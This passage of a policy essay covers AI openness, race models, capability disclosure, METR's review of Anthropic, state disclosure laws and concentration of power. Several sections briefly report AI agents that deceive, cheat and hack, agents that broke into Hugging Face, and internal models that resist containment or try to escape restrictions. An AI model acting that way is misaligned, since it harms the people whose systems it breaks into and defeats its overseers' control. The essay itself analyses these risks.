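Bostrom thought much depends on whether a government is strong enough to regulate the AIs. If it is, the AIs might compete for customers as companies do. Otherwise, he thought people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to hope they had allied with the winning side.

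### The 2026 debate about slowing down

On 28 July 2026, four days after the letter on open weights, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), which is very close to the option Bostrom feared losing.

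Amodei signed the letter and made his own proposal in September. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026, he argued, researchers had plenty to study because models could deceive, cheat and hack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executives of OpenAI and SpaceX, responded favourably.

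Amodei thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. No developer has a lead that long, so none could get the time by pausing alone, whether or not it publishes anything. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that fails, he wants it to resume as slowly as it safely can. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but wants legal limits on the speed of AI development. His plan still requires his competitors to slow down. Secrecy can protect a lead of a few months, which might be enough for Bostrom's six months of work but not for either of these plans.

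A developer might still try to extend its lead and then use the extra time for safety. Alexander has defended keeping this possibility open. The careful companies would race ahead, pause together just before AI became truly dangerous, and release a safe system at the last moment before the others caught up. The plan requires secrecy, because a company can't keep its lead if it shares its advances. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that the plan amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate. Everyone thinks they are the good side, so he prefers rules that would still work well if everyone followed them. In the race model, a team that trusts only itself has high hostility, and if all the teams are like this, they all skimp on safety. Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says the company has sometimes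 given up large parts of its lead.

Critics also suspected the leading companies of protecting their own position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the company that was winning set the pace. 凤凰网's *我们需要警惕一种情形* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news site, predicted that only two to five companies could afford the audits and lawyers such rules would require. It also predicted that the rules would hurt new American laboratories as much as Chinese open-weight ones, while open models kept improving elsewhere. This is a fair warning about how to write the rules but a weaker objection to slowing down, because a government could apply the strictest rules only to the largest training runs, which few newcomers can afford anyway.

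In *An open letter to Dario*, the software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposes a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. He expects this to slow frontier development without favouring the companies already leading it. The law might slow development by reducing what a company can earn from a new model, but each release would also wipe out the leader's advantage over everyone who downloaded it. The world as a whole might have more time, but no single developer could stop without falling behind. The law would also exempt internal models, so a company could keep its best ones private and use them to speed up its research.

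Anthropic said in its July statement that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It wanted stricter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The restrictions on chips and distillation would protect the American lead, and in another policy paper the company argues that a large lead would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts.

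Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, expects the United States and China to agree more easily on safety rules for open-weight models if they are in similar positions. If the United States proposed rules without having any capable open-weight models, China might see the proposal as an excuse to cripple its industry. If both countries published such models, both would give something up by accepting the rules. Hedlin also proposes that the leading closed laboratories sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' answers. This would shorten the lead that Anthropic wants to protect, because Chinese developers could download the resulting models.

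## Judging the disclosure of what AI systems can do

When Anthropic announced in April 2026 how well Mythos Preview could hack, a hospital could respond by installing security fixes faster, even though it had no access to the model. A criminal who read the same announcement got no new tool, and a rival company learned very little about how to build such a model. Disclosing what an AI system can do, and what its developer expects next, therefore needs to be judged separately from releasing code, data and weights.

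Bostrom expected openness about capabilities to help outsiders influence AI development or adapt to it. People could forecast the risk of losing control more accurately and spend more on preventing it if the risk proved high. A government could see when and where it needed to intervene. He tentatively judged that giving more people this foresight would be good on balance, and pointed out that it requires knowing a project's plans and abilities but not its technical details.

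Disclosure also deprives insiders of a trading advantage. Bostrom noted that whoever first learns that an important technology has become feasible can profit by trading on that knowledge. Nvidia's shares fell 17% after DeepSeek published R1, which suggests how much such knowledge could be worth.

But he noted in a footnote that in one simple model of an AI race, greater transparency about capabilities makes the race more dangerous, even if nobody learns anything that helps them build AI.

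### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, each team can gain speed by giving up safety. They solved it for three cases: the teams know no team's ability, only their own, or every team's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) also sets out these cases.

Take two teams that know each other's ability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, and success is worth 1 to it. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e), where e is the hostility between them. Overtaking doesn't pay as long as s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), which means that the leader can choose a safety level of at most

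s = Δ ÷ e.

The leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. When hostility is 1, a lead of 0.8 allows a safety level of 0.8 and leaves a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance. If neither team knew either team's ability, which ranges from 0 to 1 in this example, both would choose a safety level of 0.5.

So information makes the race safer when it reveals a large gap and more dangerous when it reveals a small one. Small gaps are more common. If both abilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the gap is below 0.5 three times in four and averages a third, so the information raises the average chance of disaster from 50% to 67%.

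The formulas give these average risks for two teams, where μ is the highest possible ability:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, hostility 1 | μ = 1, hostility 0.5 | μ = 2, hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when companies don't know even their own ability, but real companies know something about their own models. The realistic choice is between the last two rows, in which companies know either only their own ability or everyone's. Learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk. At hostility 0.5, publishing everyone's ability lowers it from 56% to 42%. The model is therefore a weaker argument against disclosure than Bostrom's footnote suggests.

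Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have since modelled information and risk in technology races between states, considering how decisive a small lead is. In the older model, the team with the highest score always wins, so a team that learns it is just behind can gain a lot by cutting a few precautions. That team has less reason to cut them if a small lead only slightly improves the odds of winning.

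*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own attitude to risk or their position. Participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew how long they had to catch up. Participants made more unsafe choices when they fell behind. A laboratory game has much lower stakes than a real race, but the result suggests that news of a rival's lead is the kind of disclosure most likely to do harm.

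News about danger can instead make teams more careful, because real teams, unlike those in the race model, don't know exactly how risky their choices are. A company may take more care if a rival's tests show that models like its own try to escape their restrictions, regardless of what the tests reveal about who is ahead.

### Agreeing on a limit and measuring it

Companies can't agree to slow down together unless each can tell whether the others are slowing down. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

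They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on which GPT-2 had done very well. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A company can publish a model's perplexity without explaining how it trained the model.

Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. A model can become much better at programming this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached its perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without breaking the agreement.

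Kaplan's criticism is a good reason to use several measures, including tests of hacking and AI research, but not to give up on limits. The exchange also shows that companies take a risk when they disclose such figures before they have an agreement. The figures help them check one another if they later agree, but otherwise the companies have only told one another how close the race is.

A much more ambitious proposal would open the research itself. In *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR discusses a plan by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Roughly, everyone could see anything an AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment a researcher could. The two countries would then discuss whatever worried them and perhaps ban it. This would disclose far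 more than capabilities, because it would give every participant the means to build the same systems. It could work only if the agreement also stopped them from using what they learned to race ahead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Capability information is hard to separate from technical information. In 2026 METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spend eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

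METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but was substantially uncertain about this.

The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which would mean the pace had barely changed, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4.

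Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, so METR had to leave out most of its best evidence. The missing material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had kept the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted evidence, and without that right readers could not have known how much of the case was missing.

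Anthropic's reason, that the information could accelerate other developers, is plausible for some of the information. A rival that knew which bottleneck mattered most could assign its best engineers to it. The reason is less convincing for forecasts, because a prediction of when AI will do most of the research doesn't tell anyone how to get there, and governments have more use for it than for almost anything else in the assessment. But a forecast could still alarm rivals into hurrying, so Anthropic's concern has some basis here too.

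Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so outsiders can't tell whether the company puts as much into safety as its public statements might lead them to expect. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

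### How published figures mislead

A company can mislead people without publishing anything false. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

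This difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that the review caused the announcement, but the review at least gave investors and the public a reason to ask about Anthropic's thresholds.

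Weak evidence can also exaggerate what AI systems can do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to explain a figure from a staff survey, and said that a third party should ideally run such surveys. In May, METR (2026) made similar complaints about the survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It said that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR did not think the report adequately supported its own conclusion.

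Standard tests eventually stop measuring progress. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating. Judging by these scores alone, progress had almost stopped. Companies have since stopped reporting them, but Anthropic's newer tests are running into the same limit, which is one reason METR's estimate could be wrong.

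An accurate announcement can still do harm if it makes rivals hurry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how companies respond to a competitor's breakthrough by rushing out their own models, often after cutting short planned safety tests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Before advertising a model to customers, a company can reduce the harm by warning the people who need to prepare. It can also help by publishing what went wrong in its tests alongside the best scores.

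### Models that only their developers have seen

These figures are less useful if the strongest models are hidden from the public. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones. It said these models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be safely released. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

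The agents that broke into Hugging Face show why Anthropic was right about that, since OpenAI was still testing them. A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its research. Withholding the model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but not from the model itself or the faster development it makes possible.

Hidden models also distort outsiders' view of that pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. Including the newest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. If he is right, a government that relied on public releases would have learned about the acceleration months late.

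There is a case for withholding the details of what a model can do. If a company announced that its secret model was a year ahead of everyone else's, its rivals might abandon their precautions to catch up. The company could instead give the public a broad description of the model's abilities and the problems it had caused, and give the exact scores to a government.

### What the states require

American states have begun to require some disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they intend to manage catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send that office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law protects employees who report dangers.

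New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours. Fines reach a million dollars for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

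These duties are useful, but a framework describes what a company plans to do, and an incident report comes after something has gone wrong. A company can provide both without telling the public how capable its best model is. An annual audit is also infrequent for a company that may now make two years' progress in one.

Another problem is that California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models of 2026 needed fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. If his count includes all the training that the law counts, those models fall below the threshold, although Anthropic may still have duties under the law because of its larger models. A legislature that wants to hear about the most capable models would do better to base the threshold on what models can do or on how much the developer spends on research.

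### Who should be told

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues for making this evidence public. She writes that companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from published papers and reports, because sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. Publication also brings in scientists who could be harmed by a loss of control but would gain much less than company employees from faster progress. It also lets people judge the evaluators, because if evaluators publish only their verdicts, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will notice.

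Her argument is strongest for evidence about dangers and methods for controlling them. An exact account of how far ahead a company is would help outside scientists less, and it could make rivals hurry.

When the AI Security Institute publishes the results of its hacking tests, it shows software companies how urgently they need to prepare, but it also helps criminals choose a model for their attacks. The benefit is probably larger than the harm, because attackers can try out open-weight models themselves, whereas few hospitals have the time or skill to do so. The institute also doesn't sell AI, so readers have less reason to suspect that its results are advertising.

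A government tester can examine open-weight models without permission, but it needs a company's cooperation to test a closed model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). On 3 December a minister told Parliament that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*). These accounts can both be true, but the refusal shows that testing closed models before release depends on companies' willingness to take part. The chair of a parliamentary committee had asked the government, after the attack on Hugging Face, whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA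 governance*, 2026).

Unlike scientists and evaluators, regulators can demand documents, keep trade secrets confidential and, if the law allows, stop a release. But they need people who understand the evidence, and the public can't easily tell whether they have ignored a warning. Selected evaluators such as METR have the expertise and can work inside a company for weeks, but they can't compel it to answer a question or act on the answer. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president said that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had done. An evaluator can give them those facts only if the company allows it.

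In late November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, but said that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work.

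Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title, accepted that there was a case for not publishing such material. But he argued that this did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence, and he asked for a copy by 11 December. His argument is the better one, because a confidential copy would give rivals nothing unless it leaked, and the committee could use it to judge whether Britain needs new laws. Anthropic could reduce the risk of a leak by letting members and a technical adviser read the report in a secure room.

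## Judging the effect on who holds power

A parliamentary committee might persuade Anthropic to let it read a confidential report, but Anthropic would still have the models the report describes. OpenAI's founders wanted to keep advanced AI from ending up with any one company. In *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Elon Musk, another founder, argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. He said in an interview quoted by Bostrom that if everyone had it, no one person or small group could have an "AI superpower".

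OpenAI now keeps its best models closed. In *Our principles*, it still promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". It proposes to do this by giving everyone access to AI and having democratic processes make the key decisions. Offering access to a service is a weaker form of sharing than releasing the weights, because the company can withdraw access.

Supporters of open weights have adopted the original argument. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, told MIT Technology Review in October 2026 that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). Seger and colleagues (2023) had earlier argued that some highly capable models might soon pose such extreme risks that developers should not open them, at least at first. The two positions are compatible, since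 a large enough danger can outweigh even the best argument for a release.

### Capture, a singleton and existing powers

People who worry about concentrated power may have different outcomes in mind, and Bostrom distinguished three. A small group might capture the benefits of AI, for example if one company's shareholders took nearly all the wealth that AI created. A singleton might form, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that could solve problems that require every country to cooperate. And AI might strengthen the governments and rich people who already have power, or let a newcomer displace them.

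A singleton could form with or without a small group capturing power. A dictator who conquered the world would create one, but so would a democratic world federation in which billions of people had a vote. One can therefore oppose capture by a small group and still hope for a singleton. Bostrom thought openness would make both less likely, because more developers would have AI of similar ability. Its effect on existing powers was harder to predict, and he thought it depended on whether computing power or ideas turned out to be scarce.

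### If computing power is scarce

When every developer has the same algorithms and code, the advantage goes to whoever has the most chips, and perhaps the best data. Bostrom expected this to tie influence over the future more closely to present wealth and power. Money buys chips, many countries have some, and governments can control them to a degree. A breakthrough in algorithms depends more on luck and could happen in a single laboratory. People would therefore have a reason to favour openness if they would rather see AI controlled by existing governments, elites and ordinary citizens, in proportion to their present wealth and power, than by whichever laboratory happened to succeed.

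Bostrom also thought that one company or small group was more likely to make a critical discovery alone than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. No company controls that much, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's computing power for AI at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, equivalent to some five million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. Openness would therefore shift influence towards existing wealth, as Bostrom expected, but much of that wealth belongs to these five American companies.

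The companies that own AI chips are not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, all with wide margins of error. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so they depend on cloud companies, and one of Anthropic's main suppliers is its competitor Google.

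These five developers probably used less than half of the world's computing power for AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest ran things like social media feeds, and some of it probably ran open-weight models. The developers' share could grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% between them and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, but their spending is growing fast. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

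Publishing a model gives everyone the same capability per copy, but some can run far more copies than others. Suppose each copy needs 20 H100s. A university with 200 can run ten copies, while Google could run 250,000 if it used all its chips. If AI does most of the world's research or hacking, how many copies someone can run may matter more than whether they can download the model.

Developers of open models also earn less money to buy chips with. China's six leading AI firms, most of which publish weights, earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some developers use licences to bargain with the owners of data centres. Lambert noted in his lecture that the licences for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require hosting businesses above a 20-million-dollar threshold to reach a separate agreement, and that the licence for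 GLM-5.3 requires the largest companies to go through a security review. He added that courts have not tested many of these terms.

### If one idea is missing

Openness could have the opposite effect if the world already had enough chips and lacked only an idea. Bostrom illustrated this in a footnote with a model that he called too simple to be realistic. Building advanced AI requires k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. The chance that one person finds a particular idea within y years is

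p = 1 − e^(−r × y),

and the chance that a group of n people finds it is

q = 1 − e^(−r × n × y).

The person and the group each need all k ideas, so the person succeeds with probability p^k and the group with probability q^k. The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed.

Suppose AI requires three ideas, everyone works for one year, and r is 0.01, so a researcher would need a century on average to find a given idea. Each competitor has to find all three ideas if development is closed, but only one if it is open and researchers have already published the other two.

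| Ideas still missing | One person's chance | Chance for a group of ten | Group's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.086% | about 875 times |
| One | 1.0% | 9.5% | about 9.6 times |

A group of ten is nearly ten times as likely as one person to find any one idea. If only one idea is missing, the chance that at least one of ten people working alone will succeed is therefore about the same as the group's. If three ideas are missing, the group's advantage over one person multiplies with each idea needed.

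The difference is even greater for a large company. If three ideas are missing, a company with 1,000 researchers is almost certain to find them all within the year, while there is only about a 0.1% chance that any one of 1,000 people working separately will find all three. If only one is missing, an outsider is as likely as a company researcher to find it first. Openness would then make it more likely that a handful of people took control of the future, which Musk hoped it would prevent.

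In this model people only have to think, but real researchers also have to test their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Someone working alone can have the missing idea but lack the computing power to show that it works or to build anything with it. And if AI systems do the research, n depends largely on how many copies a developer can run, which again favours the owners of chips.

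The model also assumes that everyone shares. Suppose researchers have published one of the three ideas, and the group of ten has found another and kept it secret. The group then needs one more idea and the outsider needs two, so the group is about 961 times as likely to succeed, a larger advantage than when nobody shared anything. A company that publishes nothing can therefore gain from other people's openness. But the model exaggerates the advantage of large groups because it assumes colleagues never duplicate work and always tell one another what they find.

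The leading developers now use so much computing power that a lone inventor looks much less likely to overtake them than the footnote suggests. A discovery that made advanced AI cheap to train would change this.

### The case against many holders

Musk's argument relies on people with AI being able to protect themselves from others who have it. They may not be able to if some technology makes attack much cheaper than defence. Bostrom imagined a case in which it became cheap to engineer a microorganism that could devastate the natural environment, but remained prohibitively expensive to protect against it. He expected that if many independent groups could make the microorganism, one would eventually release it, perhaps by accident, in a war or in a blackmail attempt.

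If each holder independently had a 0.1% chance of releasing the organism in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 1% with ten holders and 63% with a thousand. Giving the victims AI too would not help if there were no affordable defence. Most people who download a model still lack the laboratory skill to count as holders, but more capable AI may reduce the skill required. Nobody can be sure which technologies will favour attackers.

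A singleton could enforce a worldwide ban on such a technology. Separate countries could also agree to a ban, but, as with a pause, agreement is harder to reach among many countries than among a few. This difficulty is Bostrom's main reason for thinking a world without a singleton might be dangerous, even if power were shared more fairly.

His other reason concerns AI systems that have minds and can suffer. Suppose running a digital worker costs one dollar an hour and its work earns two. Its owner makes more copies, competitors do the same, and the price of the work falls until it earns barely more than a dollar. Owners then can't afford to give the workers rest or anything else that makes them less productive. If one country required better treatment, companies could move the software abroad almost at once. Only a rule that applied everywhere would stop this, and Bostrom saw little reason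 to expect that the most competitive programs would also have the best lives.

Taking these effects together, he tentatively thought that closer competition would probably make the political problem worse, if the aim is to reduce existential risk. His judgement depends heavily on what kind of singleton one expects.

### The case against few holders

Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. A small group with AI that could do these jobs would depend on far fewer people's consent. If no other country could challenge the group, it might stay in power indefinitely, with no outside power left to correct its mistakes. That would be an existential catastrophe too, so the risk of such a tyranny should be weighed on the same scale as the risk of a released microorganism.

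Concentration already matters in less extreme ways. Three providers account for roughly 88% of American enterprises' use of AI through programming interfaces, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for Reflection, which develops open-weight models. These providers can change their terms, and governments can pressure them. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals anywhere from using Anthropic's most advanced models. No government could have done that to people who already had the weights.

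Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives the example of a dissident planning a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and her government may demand them or send spies to steal them. She may also be unable to pay, because closed services usually require a card from a trusted bank. Running a model on her own laptop avoids both problems. Gladstein writes in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, that activists have already used AI to build tools for organising protests more securely and for helping the families of jailed dissidents.

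Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the AI assistants that activists need. An activist's government can download the same model, and has far more chips to run it for surveillance. Open distribution doesn't prevent every kind of concentration of power either. Gladstein praises Nvidia for acquiring Hugging Face, but the acquisition means the main supplier of AI chips also owns the main site for downloading models, and a government can block that site.

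Open weights therefore protect people better against surveillance, exclusion and high prices than against a group trying to seize power with AI. Such a group would probably have a stronger internal model than its opponents and run many more copies of it. The opponents would still be better off with a model a few months behind than with none, especially if they used it to find flaws in their own defences. Laws that limit what a company or government may do with its AI would address the danger more directly, provided an independent body could enforce them.

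Openness also affects which kind of group could take control. Bostrom pointed out that publishing science and code makes it harder for a government to nationalise AI, because people in other countries would have it too. Publishing information about capabilities makes nationalisation easier, because the government can see when to step in. Someone who trusts an elected government more than a company's board would see easier nationalisation as an advantage, but in a dictatorship it would be a reason for alarm.

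### Dependence on other countries' models

The leading closed models are American, so open-weight models give other countries an alternative, usually a Chinese one. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted new models adapted from existing open ones. The share based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while the share based on European Union models fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at scientific papers that used a single family of models. Of those that used an open-weight family in 2026, 61% used a Chinese one, and about 50% used Alibaba's Qwen.

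The study concluded that scientists who move from GPT to Qwen or DeepSeek still depend on AI developers, but that this dependence is spread across more of them. It found little evidence that scientists choose Qwen and DeepSeek because they are open. Papers from Chinese institutions were more likely than others to use Chinese open-weight models, but no more likely to use other open-weight models.

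African developers seem to care more about practical matters than about a model's nationality. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes their choice as one of affordability, access and agency. A Ugandan coffee grower, for example, exchanges information about crops and farm management using Sunflower, a language model whose developers built it on Alibaba's Qwen3. *非洲的开发者们更愿意使用中国AI模型* (总台环球资讯广播, 2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of a New York Times report, says developers compared using a Chinese model to owning a house and using a closed American model to renting one. The broadcaster has an obvious interest in the story, but the comparison is partly right, because Alibaba can't take back the copy that Sunflower's developers downloaded.

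But the developers also rely on Alibaba for the next version. If Chinese companies stopped publishing and nobody replaced them, open models' lag behind the closed frontier would grow within a year from 4–7 months to 16–19 months. A downloaded model also reflects its original developer's decisions about which political subjects it will discuss and how. The broadcaster reports that Chinese companies give African developers free computing power and engineering help, and the companies can withdraw both.

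China has its own reasons to support open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes open models as a way to reduce reliance on technology that foreigners control. In its "AI Plus" policy of 2025, the government called for a thriving open source ecosystem. If other countries build on Chinese models, China also gains influence abroad that the United States can't easily take away by controlling chip exports.

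Hedlin wants the American government to respond by promising tens of billions of dollars, paid only on delivery, to developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. Uganda would then have a second supplier, and both suppliers would find it harder to exploit developers who could switch. Uganda would still not be independent, because the United States hosts about 75% of the world's computing capacity, by one estimate Hedlin cites. Few countries are close to building leading models. By another count he cites, the United States developed 59 significant AI models in 2025 and China 35, while France and the United Kingdom developed one each.

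## Deciding how to count present and future generations

The Ugandan coffee grower who uses Sunflower benefits from an open model this season. If openness also made human extinction slightly more likely, she would share that risk with everyone else alive, and extinction would also prevent future generations from existing. Two people who agree about every effect of a release can still disagree about whether it is good if they give different weight to those future generations.

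The person-affecting view gives strong priority to people who already exist. Its main argument is that good and bad things have to happen to somebody. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child haven't harmed anyone, because the child never exists. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills everyone alive at the time, and the absence of later generations adds little or nothing to how bad it is.

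*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) points out that counting only whether particular people are made better or worse off gives little guidance about the distant future. Almost any large decision changes which children people conceive. Someone alive in 2150 after a reckless release would probably not have existed without it, so they can't complain that it made their life worse.

The impersonal view counts everyone's welfare equally, whenever they live. The main argument for it is that when a person is born seems irrelevant to how much their suffering matters. If a company buries poison that will injure a child in 200 years, the fact that the child doesn't exist yet is a poor excuse, and so is the fact that a different child would have been born if the company had buried the poison elsewhere. But the view implies that failing to create happy people is a serious loss, which many people find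 hard to believe.

### What people alive today could gain from speed

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom thought that even modestly faster AI development could matter to people already alive, who were dying at a rate of "almost 1% per year". Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, might cure most diseases and reverse ageing, but anyone who died shortly before it arrived would miss these benefits.

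Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.75% of the world's population of about 8.3 billion each year, somewhat less than his earlier figure.

Suppose openness brings such AI forward by six months and the AI ends ordinary deaths. About 31 million people who would have died in those months survive, or

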